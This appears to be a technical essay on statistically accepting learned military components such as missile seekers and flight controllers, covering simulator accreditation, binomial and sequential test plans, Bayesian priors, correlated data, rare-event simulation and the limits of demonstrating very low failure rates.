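Accreditation can take years. The F-35's simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), is a well-documented example, although the F-35 is a piloted aircraft rather than a learned component. In the JSE, pilots in replica cockpits fly against simulated modern air defences and aircraft that no open-air range can provide.

The JSE was the F-35 programme's second attempt at a simulation. The first was the Verification Simulation, or VSim. DOT&E warned in an early assessment, *F-35 JSF*, that the programme might fail to finish or validate VSim. It later blamed poor management by the programme office and its contractor for their failure to deliver an adequate version after eight years of planning, in a passage quoted by the watchdog group POGO in *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*. The government then led the development of the JSE itself.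 According to Smith, the only part outside the government's direct control was the model of the F-35, known as "F-35 In A Box".

The JSE was originally due in 2017, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability*. In April 2016 Gilmore (2016), then the director of DOT&E, told the Senate that the lack of a simulator would probably not delay the start of operational testing but would make the test less adequate. Formal trials began without the simulator in December 2018. In August 2020 the programme office concluded that it did not fully represent the F-35 and could not be used until it was fixed, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

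Delays continued until late 2022, when the F-35's operational testers proposed what AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test centre, calls a "non-traditional" approach. The testers joined the validation team and took over management of the JSE programme. This sped up the work, but the team waiting to use the simulator was now helping to validate it.

The F-35 test's executive committee accredited the JSE, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. It still had 65 known deficiencies, some in the F-35 model and others in the simulated surroundings and threats, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. DOT&E reviewed the measures for dealing with them and judged the test would be adequate. Pilots flew the 64 required trials in about three weeks, finishing on 21 September. By the end of that month, manufacturers had built 628 F-35s for the US services. Full-rate production, which had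 been waiting for these results, followed in March 2024.

That accreditation covered one version of the aircraft. In August 2024, engineers began integrating a model with newer F-35 software into the existing simulator. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that formal accreditation was planned for early in the fiscal year beginning in October 2026, more than two years after the upgrade began.

Developers can retrain a neural network in days, and the new version may be affected by a rendering flaw that did not affect the old one. For a seeker, the team can keep its pairs of real and rendered images and run them through each new network, which takes hours and requires no new flights. Checking the simulator is harder for a retrained flight controller, which may fly into situations that the recorded flights never reached. The team would then need new flights to validate the simulator in those situations.

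## Statistical acceptance tests

An acceptance plan for trials on a range or in an accredited simulator sets the number of trials, n, and the maximum number of failures allowed, c, before the test begins. The programme accepts the component if it fails at most c of the n trials.

### Calculating the risks of a plan

Suppose the trials are independent and the component fails each one with the same probability p. A particular sequence with i failures then has probability pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. Multiplying by the number of such sequences, and adding up every number of failures that the plan allows, gives the chance of acceptance:

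P(accept) = sum from i = 0 to c of (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve plots this chance against p. It falls from 1 for a component that never fails to 0 for one that always does. More trials make the fall steeper, and a higher c moves it towards higher failure rates. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a component at the failure rate the buyer wants to rule out. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one at a failure rate that ought to pass.

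The smallest plans allow no failures. The formula then shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the buyer wants this to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence and p the failure rate to rule out. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

The seeker must miss no more than 10% of valid vehicles. Showing this at 90% confidence takes 22 detections in a row, because ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.9 = 21.9. The seeker must also accept no more than 1% of non-targets, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 299 non-targets without a false acceptance. The 95% means that a seeker that falsely accepts 1% or more of non-targets would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that this particular seeker has a 95% probability of meeting the requirement.

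*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) approximates the number of failure-free trials needed as n ≈ ln(1 ÷ (1 − C)) ÷ p, where C is the confidence level and p is the failure-rate limit. A limit ten times stricter therefore needs about ten times as many trials. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials, and ruling out rates far below that requires other kinds of evidence.

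With rates this close to zero, an approximate interval can lead to the wrong decision. In an example from *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a common approximation put the lower limit for a proportion at 1.53%, which suggested that the proportion exceeded 1%. The exact binomial test did not support that conclusion.

### The cost to the maker

A zero-failure plan is cheap for the buyer and harsh on the maker. A seeker that falsely accepts only 0.1% of non-targets, ten times better than required, still fails the 299-trial plan about 26% of the time. Allowing a few failures helps, but the test has to grow to keep the consumer's risk at 5%:

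| False acceptances allowed | Non-targets needed | Chance of failing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of failing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% | 61% |

A component that is only twice as good as the limit needs a much longer test than one with a wider margin. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies systems that answer only when they are confident, uses the binomial sum to calculate a component's chance of earning its certificate. Any component better than the limit can pass in principle, but the number of trials needed for a good chance of passing can rise rapidly as the margin shrinks. In *KinyaMed* (2026), which concerns a medical text dataset, demonstrating that a classifier catches more than 91% of critical cases takes 145 test cases if the true figure is 97%, 365 if it is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%. The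 team therefore has to guess the true figure before it can decide how long to test.

The underlying problem is often that the specification gives one performance level when the test plan requires two. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, recommends choosing both a level that should pass and a level that should fail. If these are 90% and 80%, and the risk of a wrong result at each level is at most 10%, the plan requires 86 trials and allows up to 12 failures. Cutting both risks to 5% increases the number of trials to 139. Keeping the risks at 10% but raising the level that should fail to 85% increases it to 288.

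According to Truett, DoD programmes often set only one required performance level, and testers assume that the system falls short of it until the data show otherwise. If the requirement is 90% and the plan allows at most one failure in 50 trials, a system that succeeds in 95% of trials has only a 28% chance of passing.

The seeker's 90% is ambiguous in this way. The 22-trial plan treats 90% as a level that should fail, so it rejects a seeker that detects 95% of vehicles about two times in three. Truett's 86-trial plan treats 90% as a level that should pass, so a seeker that detects only 82% passes about one time in five. Someone who knows the mission has to decide which mistake is worse. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning* sets no default for either risk and asks each programme to justify its own.

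### Stopping early

A test plan with a fixed number of trials wastes some of them when the result is clear before the end. During the Second World War, a captain in the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending anti-aircraft gunnery tests early. The statistician Abraham Wald responded in 1943 with the sequential probability ratio test (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, 2020).

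After every trial, testers calculate how much better an unacceptable failure rate p₁ explains the results than an acceptable rate p₀. With f failures and s successes so far, the ratio is

R = (p₁ ÷ p₀)^f × [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^s

After each trial in a sequential probability ratio test, testers calculate R, the probability of the results so far at a specified unacceptable failure rate divided by their probability at a specified acceptable rate. They also set α, the producer's risk of having an acceptable component rejected, and β, the consumer's risk of accepting an unacceptable one, before testing begins. Testers reject the component once R reaches (1 − β) ÷ α, accept it once R falls to β ÷ (1 − α), and otherwise run another trial.

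With Truett's levels, a 10% miss rate to pass and 20% to fail, and both risks at 10%, each miss adds 0.693 to a running logarithmic score and each detection subtracts 0.118. The test ends in acceptance if the score falls to −2.197 and in rejection if it rises to +2.197. Nineteen straight detections are enough to accept the seeker, and each miss raises the number of detections needed by about six. By Wald's approximation, the test averages about 48 trials if the seeker detects 90% of targets and about 40 if it detects 80%, compared with 86 for the fixed plan. An unlucky run can go well past 86, so according to a military handbook that Wojton and colleagues cite, planners should allow for a maximum length instead of the expected one.

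Two-stage plans are simpler to schedule, but a plan that tests few devices on average can still be a poor test. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing*, from DoD's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC), describes an illustrative plan that it doesn't claim is optimal. The plan tests 20 devices and accepts the design if at least 16 survive, rejects it if 13 or fewer do, and tests 20 more if 14 or 15 do. If true reliability is 90%, the plan accepts the design 98% of the time and tests an average of only 21 devices. But it also accepts a design with 80% reliability, which RAC calls unacceptable, about 67% of the time.

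Wojton and colleagues found that recent DoD testing has underused sequential methods. Programmes tend to write the number of runs into their test plans early. Scoring a trial can also take longer than the gap before the next one, and the parties may disagree about the score. A seeker test could easily have these problems if analysts need a week to agree on what was visible in the fog.

Testers can't validly shorten a fixed-size test by checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good. For roughly normal data, five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level produce a false positive about 14% of the time. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) proposes Pocock's method, used in clinical trials, which sets a stricter threshold at each look to keep the overall error rate at its intended level. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops STEP, a stopping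 rule for comparing two learned robot controllers. In its simulations, rerunning an ordinary fixed-size test after every trial exceeded the error limit, while STEP stayed within it and needed fewer trials than older sequential methods. A programme could use such a rule to test whether a retrained flight controller outperforms its predecessor.

*AdaStop* (2026) offers stopping rules for teams that pay to label test inputs in the hope of finding faults. Its default rule stops testing when the estimated chance that the next label reveals a fault falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a fault. Another stops after k labels in a row without a fault. These rules are sensible ways to manage a labelling budget, but they don't demonstrate that a component meets a requirement. If testers kept going until they saw 22 straight detections, a seeker that detects only 80% of vehicles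 would reach that run after about 670 passes on average.

### Using earlier test data

A programme usually has results from development by the time of the acceptance test, and a Bayesian plan takes them into account. It represents testers' beliefs about the detection rate as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. After s detections and f misses, the parameters become a + s and b + f. The team accepts the seeker if enough of the area under the curve lies above 90%.

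With a = b = 1, which treats every detection rate as equally likely, 21 straight detections give a 90% probability that the rate is at least 90%. This is almost the same number as in the classical plan. If the seeker detected 95 of 100 vehicles in development and the team counts those results in full, the probability is already about 95% and no further trials are necessary. If the team counts them at a fifth of their weight, because the range was flat and the weather fine, it needs 17 more straight detections. The choice of weight can therefore matter more than the outcome of the acceptance test, and the buyer should agree to it before seeing the results.

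DOT&E compares a classical and a Bayesian test for a vehicle, each allowing one failure at a 10% consumer's risk. The classical test takes 7,780 miles with a 58% producer's risk, and the Bayesian test takes 2,940 miles with a 5% producer's risk. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since Bayesian plans usually define consumer's risk as the chance that a system is bad given that it passed. The reduction in mileage also depends entirely on the earlier data being relevant. DOT&E wants programmes to score development failures by the same rules as operational ones and to account for the conditions of each test, and it warns against pooling all the results into one average.

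A large dataset can make the calculated uncertainty too small. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts with a learned traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The standard formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The method then adds a manually chosen amount to account for doubts about the dataset's quality. The size of that addition is a judgement, but omitting it would assume that the data are perfect.

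### Frames from the same flight

All these calculations assume independent trials, and video breaks that assumption badly. If a seeker mistakes a bus for a tank in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, which shows the same bus from almost the same place. For n frames in groups of m, the equivalent number of independent frames is

n_eff = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Three hundred frames from ten flights, with a correlation of 0.5 within each flight, are worth 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 19. If none of the 300 shows a false acceptance, a team that treats them as independent will report that the rate is below 1%. Nineteen independent frames would support a limit of only about 15%.

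Recording more video on the same flights hardly helps. Three thousand frames from the ten flights provide only about as much information as 20 independent frames. Matching 299 independent frames would take about 155 flights of 30 frames each.

If no frame fails in a zero-failure test, the results contain no information about ρ, the correlation between frames from the same flight. The team has to estimate ρ from earlier tests, or perhaps from how the network's confidence varies within and between flights. It is safer to count each flight as one trial, which fails if any frame fails. A flight is also the natural unit for testing a learned flight controller, since one bad gust affects the rest of the flight.

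Generated data have the same weakness. *KinyaMed* builds its examples from a small set of seed phrases and describes its effective sample size as closer to the number of seeds than to the number of examples. By the same reasoning, 10,000 rendered images of three vehicle models may provide little more evidence about vehicles in general than three vehicles would.

### Matching the operational profile

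An acceptance test estimates the failure rate for the mix of conditions in the test. The estimate applies to missions only if that mix matches the operational profile, the probability distribution of the conditions the component will meet in use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Both tested competently, but neither figure is right for Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy there would be about 91%.

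DoD Manual 5000.101 requires an independent, operationally representative test dataset, which should grow until it covers the operational space "with statistical significance". The manual suggests measuring how closely the data match the real environment but gives no sample size or confidence level.

Wiesbrock proposes a way to write the profile down, using automatic trains as an example. Engineers list the things that can occur, such as signals, vehicles and weather, and divide each property into classes. They give each class a probability and describe the main dependencies, for instance that summer days tend to be warmer. An algorithm then fills in the probabilities of the combinations, and testers draw test cases at random from the completed profile. Ideally, engineers keep dividing classes until the component is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, though Wiesbrock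 admits that this can hardly be done systematically.

The sample size comes from a formula much like the one used earlier to compare clear weather with fog. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and the team expects a true rate p of about half that,

n ≥ [z₁₋α × √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² ÷ (p − p₀)²

where α and β are again the producer's and consumer's risks, and the z values come from the normal distribution. For the seeker's 1% limit, an expected rate of 0.5%, a 10% producer's risk and a 5% consumer's risk, this gives about 2,600 non-targets. That is nearly nine times the zero-failure plan, which would reject the same seeker 78% of the time.

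Teams can also re-weight existing results. Suppose a designed experiment used equal numbers of clear and foggy passes, and the seeker detected 95% of vehicles in clear weather and 75% in fog. The plain average is 85%. The weighted average is 93% for a theatre with fog on 10% of missions and 89%, just below the requirement, for one with fog on 30%. As Wiesbrock notes, re-weighting changes the statistical significance, so the team can't compare the new figure with the original pass mark.

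Wiesbrock argues that a rough profile of operating conditions is better than none. That seems right for trains, because an operator can count signals and foggy days. A weapons programme cannot measure the conditions of a future war in advance, and the enemy will choose some of them, so it would do better to write several plausible profiles and require the component to pass under each.

### Conditions that an average hides

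Even with a perfect profile, a test measures only average performance. The flawed seeker described earlier, which misses every netted vehicle at long range in fog, would pass Truett's 86-trial plan more than nine times in ten. Wiesbrock gives a civil example, a train system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. The system misses dark-skinned people at twice that rate and light-skinned people at a hundredth of it, so with equal numbers of each, its average is about the limit. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately.

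Dividing the seeker's trials by weather and camouflage makes six groups, and 22 passes in each makes 132. This would almost certainly expose the flaw, because the seeker detects only 64% of netted vehicles in fog. But it also makes the test much more likely to reject a good seeker. One that detects 98% of vehicles in every group has only a 7% chance of completing all 132 passes without a miss. Allowing one miss per group raises that chance to about 31%, but requires 38 passes in each group, or 228 in total.

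Testing several groups also makes it harder to be confident in all the results together. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that separate 95% limits on many kinds of error don't give 95% confidence in all of them at once. One remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the groups. Dividing a 10% risk equally among the six groups raises the requirement from 22 straight detections to 39 in each.

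Whether the test needs this correction depends on how approval will be granted. If the seeker must pass in all six groups, 22 trials per group are enough without it, because a seeker that is bad in fog has at most a 10% chance of passing in fog. If the official will approve the seeker for whichever groups it passes, the correction is needed, because a seeker that is just at the limit in all six has about a 47% chance of being approved for at least one.

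### Retraining

After a model is retrained, the count of error-free trials restarts at zero, even if it had reached 250, because retraining that slightly improves recognition of tanks in fog could also make the model start accepting buses as targets.

Testers can run the old withheld images through the new network, but the results are valid only if those images have not influenced it. This is hard to maintain, because developers who learn which images the network got wrong can train on similar ones, and the withheld set gradually becomes part of the development data. Manual 5000.101 requires test plans to state when and how often developers train a model and what retesting follows. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found that DoD's main procedure for buying software gives weak or no direction on what should trigger retraining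 or how to manage performance drift.

Repeated attempts also make the true risk higher than the calculated risk. A seeker that detects exactly 90% of vehicles has about a 10% chance of passing the 22-trial plan. If developers submit five retrained versions, each no better than the last, and testers use fresh trials each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Adjusting the confidence threshold until the seeker passes has a similar effect, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* warns that choosing a threshold on the test data changes the number of trials required. The programme should choose the version and the threshold on one set of images, then test them together once on images that were not used to choose them.

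## Demonstrating very low failure rates

A fuze sets off a weapon's warhead, and its safety mechanism has to stop the warhead from arming too early. The US fuze safety standard, MIL-STD-1316, sets limits that are far stricter than the seeker's 1%. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a briefing from the US Army's armaments centre, lists them for launched munitions:

| Stage | Fuze arms | Fuze functions |
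|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. Fuze designers rely mainly on analysis instead. They draw a fault tree, a diagram of how separate faults could combine to cause an accident. If two independent locks must both fail before the fuze arms, their failure probabilities multiply, so if each fails once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million. Showing that a lock meets the one-in-a-thousand rate takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

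Redington reports that the Army's fuze review board assumes software and microprocessor logic will fail with a probability of about 100%, so the physical locks must meet the limit on their own. This approach is also sensible for a learned component if a physical lock can block the dangerous action. But a physical lock cannot distinguish a bus from a tank, so a seeker that must almost never accept a bus as a target needs evidence about the network itself.

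### The limits of black-box testing

Two papers from 1993 argue that testers can't get this evidence just by running the software and counting failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a typical aircraft requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software fails once in about ten billion hours. One unit would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 units running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

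Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an assessor should believe after a perfect test. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

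R(t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. An assessor with earlier evidence can use a more general formula,

R(t) = [(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

where a and b describe the prior belief. With a = 1, the median time to failure is b + t₀. To claim a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor must therefore already believe in a median of 999,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence comes from the belief and almost none from the test.

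Redundancy may add less reliability than expected, because separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. If three programs vote and each fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

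Testing can't justify the assumption of independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test would probably show no joint failures, and a team that took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

These arguments don't set one numerical limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that readers had credited them with such limits. They say that faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, which makes it more important to be able to trust the test equipment and the answers it checks against. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified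 in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that this is practical in every such case.

If a computer can test one seeker image in a tenth of a second, it can test three million in about three and a half days, which is easily manageable. The harder task now is to obtain three million independent, correctly labelled images, in the proportions the missile will encounter, from a simulator that can be trusted at that level of detail.

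### Rare-event simulation

If the simulator is good enough, testers can estimate a small failure probability with far fewer runs than plain sampling needs. With N random runs and a failure probability p, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by p) is

√[(1 − p) ÷ (N × p)] ≈ 1 ÷ √(N × p)

To estimate a failure rate with a relative error of 10%, testers need to see about 100 failures. If the rate is one in a million, that takes about 100 million runs.

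Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability density of scenario x in use, and let I(x) equal 1 if the scenario causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Testers draw scenarios from a different density, q(x), that favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

p = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) × [f(x) ÷ q(x)] × q(x) dx

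The estimate is therefore the average of I(x) × f(x) ÷ q(x) over the runs drawn from q. Each failure counts as less than one, and the more q raises its probability relative to f, the less it counts.

A hypothetical flight controller breaks its height limit when a downdraught is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. If downdraughts follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in a million flights. Testers could instead draw downdraughts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so that about half the runs fail. To correct for this, they would count a failure at exactly 4.75 as 0.000013 of a failure. Estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% would then take about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

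This works so well only because the testers knew where the failures were. Suppose the controller also fails in equally extreme updraughts, which doubles the true rate to two in a million. The same 540 runs would almost certainly contain none of those updraughts, so the testers would still report about one in a million with a 10% error, and they could not tell from the results that the estimate was wrong.

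Importance sampling can also become unreliable when there are many variables, and a seeker's image has thousands of pixels. If testers shift just 100 independent normal variables by half a standard deviation each, the average squared weight is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

Subset simulation needs less knowledge of where the failures are. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, using a score such as the lowest height minus 150 metres. If F₁ to F₆ are increasingly dangerous sets of scenarios, each inside the one before, and F₆ is the set of failures, then

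p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅)

Six stages of one in ten multiply to one in a million. The procedure is:

1. Run N random scenarios and keep the worst-scoring 10%.
2. Make small random changes to the survivors, accepting or rejecting each change so that likely scenarios remain more common than unlikely ones. Also reject any scenario that scores better than the cut-off.
3. When there are N scenarios again, keep the worst 10% and repeat until the cut-off reaches failure.

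If all the runs were independent, the squared relative error would be roughly the sum of (1 − pᵢ) ÷ (N × pᵢ) over the stages, which is 6 × 9 ÷ N. A thousand runs per stage, or 6,000 in total, would give an error of about 23%. Reducing the error to 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total. The runs are not fully independent, because the altered scenarios resemble the ones they came from, so more would be needed. Even three times as many would be only about a thousandth of the number of plain runs required.

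Choosing the cut-offs from the same runs adds a small bias that shrinks as N grows, but the bias from a misleading score may not shrink at any practical N. For example, if a network accepts buses with one pattern on the roof, and all buses without the pattern score as equally safe, the early stages cannot pick out the scenarios closest to failure, and the method can miss those failures completely.

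Any error in the assumed probabilities also causes an error in both methods' estimates. If real downdraughts vary 10% more than those in the model, the controller's true failure rate is almost eight times higher than the estimate. Engineers can rarely check the tail of a weather model that closely.

Researchers have applied these methods to learned systems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite a test that used importance sampling on a complete self-driving system. They note that such approaches typically need detailed data, fully specified prior beliefs or a validated simulation.

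### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor needs strong prior beliefs, but an ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which few assessors could justify. They may be able to say only that they are 90% sure the rate is below some target. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable result from all the distributions that fit this limited statement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

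Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, adapted it to self-driving cars. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious target ε, and wants to show that it is below a less strict limit p. In the worst case after n tests without a failure, all the favourable belief sits at exactly ε and all the doubt sits just above p. The confidence is then

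C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For small rates, solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[C ÷ (1 − C) × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

Suppose the seeker must accept fewer than one bus in a million, and its developers aimed for one in 100 million. For 95% confidence that it meets the limit:

| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
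| 90% | 755,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical plan also needs three million, so a 50% prior belief that the target has been met barely shortens the test. A 90% belief cuts the test to a quarter. At 95%, the assessor already has the required confidence and the test is unnecessary. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, showing that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million death-free miles with the classical method. A 90% belief that the car is 100 times safer reduces this to 69 million, while a 10% belief raises it to 476 million.

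The argument therefore depends on what justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. A developer's record is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n comparable projects, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the next project a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of succeeding. Reaching 90% takes eight successes, and each of those eight components must have been shown to meet the target.

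A single failure greatly weakens this kind of argument. If one of the seeker's tests fails, and the assessor assumes only that its true failure rate can't be below one in a trillion, the number of tests required rises from 755,000 to about 14.6 million. The least favourable distribution is now one in which a good seeker would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this seeker is bad.

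Knowing the type of failure can also affect whether further testing restores confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a classifier that allows or overrides a self-driving car's planned movements. It makes one error after running long enough to give 95% confidence. If the assessor knows only that an error occurred, a finite number of further successes restores that confidence, but no number is enough if the assessor knows the error was a false alarm and has assumed a minimum only for the total error rate.

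This happens because the assumptions allow for a good classifier whose errors are all missed detections, and observing a false alarm rules that classifier out. Hiding the type of error therefore makes the classifier look better. Assuming a small minimum rate for each type of error makes the number finite again. These results are calculated for an illustrative scenario, not measured on a real network, but they show why a seeker's test log should distinguish missed tanks from buses accepted as targets.

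Retraining raises a similar problem. Suppose the old version in the driving example has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor's strong belief about the target applies to the old version, while for the new one the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse.

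Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate a different quantity, the chance that the next m uses will all succeed. If a seeker has passed a million tests without a failure, the chance that it passes another million is 50% with no prior opinion. By their formula, the chance is at least 82% with 50% prior confidence that the seeker meets the one-in-100-million target, and at least 96% with 90% confidence. A belief that hardly shortened the previous test therefore makes a much bigger difference here. The least favourable prior distribution depends on the question, so a team can't reuse the worst case from one claim for another.

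These results assume independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines dependent trials and finds, in a self-driving example, that confidence can grow towards certainty when the record includes some failures. This may be because assessors can see how strongly failures cluster only if some have occurred.

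*Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), funded by the Pentagon's test office, develops Bayesian methods for combining contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational results. The methods are intended to help field weapons faster, so the paper is not evidence that they can support a claim of a one-in-a-million failure rate.

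### Dividing the input space into cells

Another approach divides the possible inputs into cells and weights each cell by how often the component will meet it. If cell i has weight wᵢ and failure rate pᵢ, the overall rate is

P = sum of wᵢ × pᵢ

Dividing the inputs into cells doesn't by itself reduce the amount of testing needed. If the seeker's 864 combinations are equally common and testers run n trials in each, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−864 × n × P). Ruling out a failure probability P of one in a million still takes three million trials, or 3,468 per cell. Uneven testing is worse, because all the failures might be in the cell that got the fewest trials relative to its weight.

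Dividing the inputs into cells reduces the number of tests needed only if engineers know something about how the network behaves within a cell. If they could prove that it gives the same answer everywhere in a cell, one correct test would be enough for that cell. But such proofs cover only small regions, and there are far too many of these regions to test. Even if each pixel of a 64 × 64 grey image is classed only as "dark" or "light", there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Cells based on factors such as weather and range are few enough to test, but the network can give different answers for images within the same cell.

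Wiesbrock describes a study that tested an image classifier using the network's own classes as cells and needed smaller samples than plain random testing. The reduction depended on assuming that the training and validation data were complete and representative, which is a large part of what testing a weapon is supposed to establish.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than failures, and extreme-value theory offers a formula for extrapolating from them. Under fairly broad conditions, the amount by which a measurement exceeds a high threshold follows a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability of exceeding the threshold by more than y is then

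P = ζ × (1 + ξ × y ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

where ζ is the proportion of runs that cross the threshold, σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζ × e^(−y ÷ σ).

Suppose the flight controller must stay above 150 metres. In 10,000 independent flights, it dips below 200 metres on 100 of them, by an average of 5.43 metres. It would have to dip 50 metres below that level to break the limit. With ξ = 0, the estimated probability of this is 0.01 × e^(−50 ÷ 5.43), or about one in a million. This method appears to need far fewer than three million flights.

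But with only 100 near misses, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1. If the average dip is held fixed, ξ = 0.1 gives a probability of about nine in a million, and ξ = −0.1 gives about one in eight billion. Both values of ξ fit the data reasonably well, yet the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 60,000.

The method also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for an aircraft's height in turbulence, but much less so for a classifier. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software fails on specific combinations of events that are not obvious, rather than when some identifiable stress becomes too great. A seeker that accepts one unusual bus as a target with 99% confidence may never have come close to accepting any other bus. Zhao and colleagues similarly reject basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take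 over from self-driving cars.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

All these methods estimate a failure rate for a stated mix of conditions, which an enemy can change. If the enemy knows the seeker's weaknesses and can choose the conditions freely, the overall failure rate becomes the rate in the worst cell. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million in each of the 864 cells would take about 2.6 billion trials. Conservative Bayesian inference has the same problem. In Zhao and colleagues' model of a change of environment, an assessor with 90% confidence in the target must be more than 10% confident that the new conditions are no worse, or the guaranteed confidence is zero, however long the system has run without failure. Even 10% could be optimistic when an enemy is trying to make conditions worse.

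This is a good objection to a single failure rate for combat, but some other rates are still meaningful. The fuze limit of one in a million applies before launch, when the weapon is mostly held by its own side, and becomes looser afterwards. A military can record frequencies for storage and handling. Even so, the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, which designs fuzes for missiles and bombs, says it takes a conservative approach partly because safety failure rates are difficult to determine with confidence in all situations, including accidents and combat.

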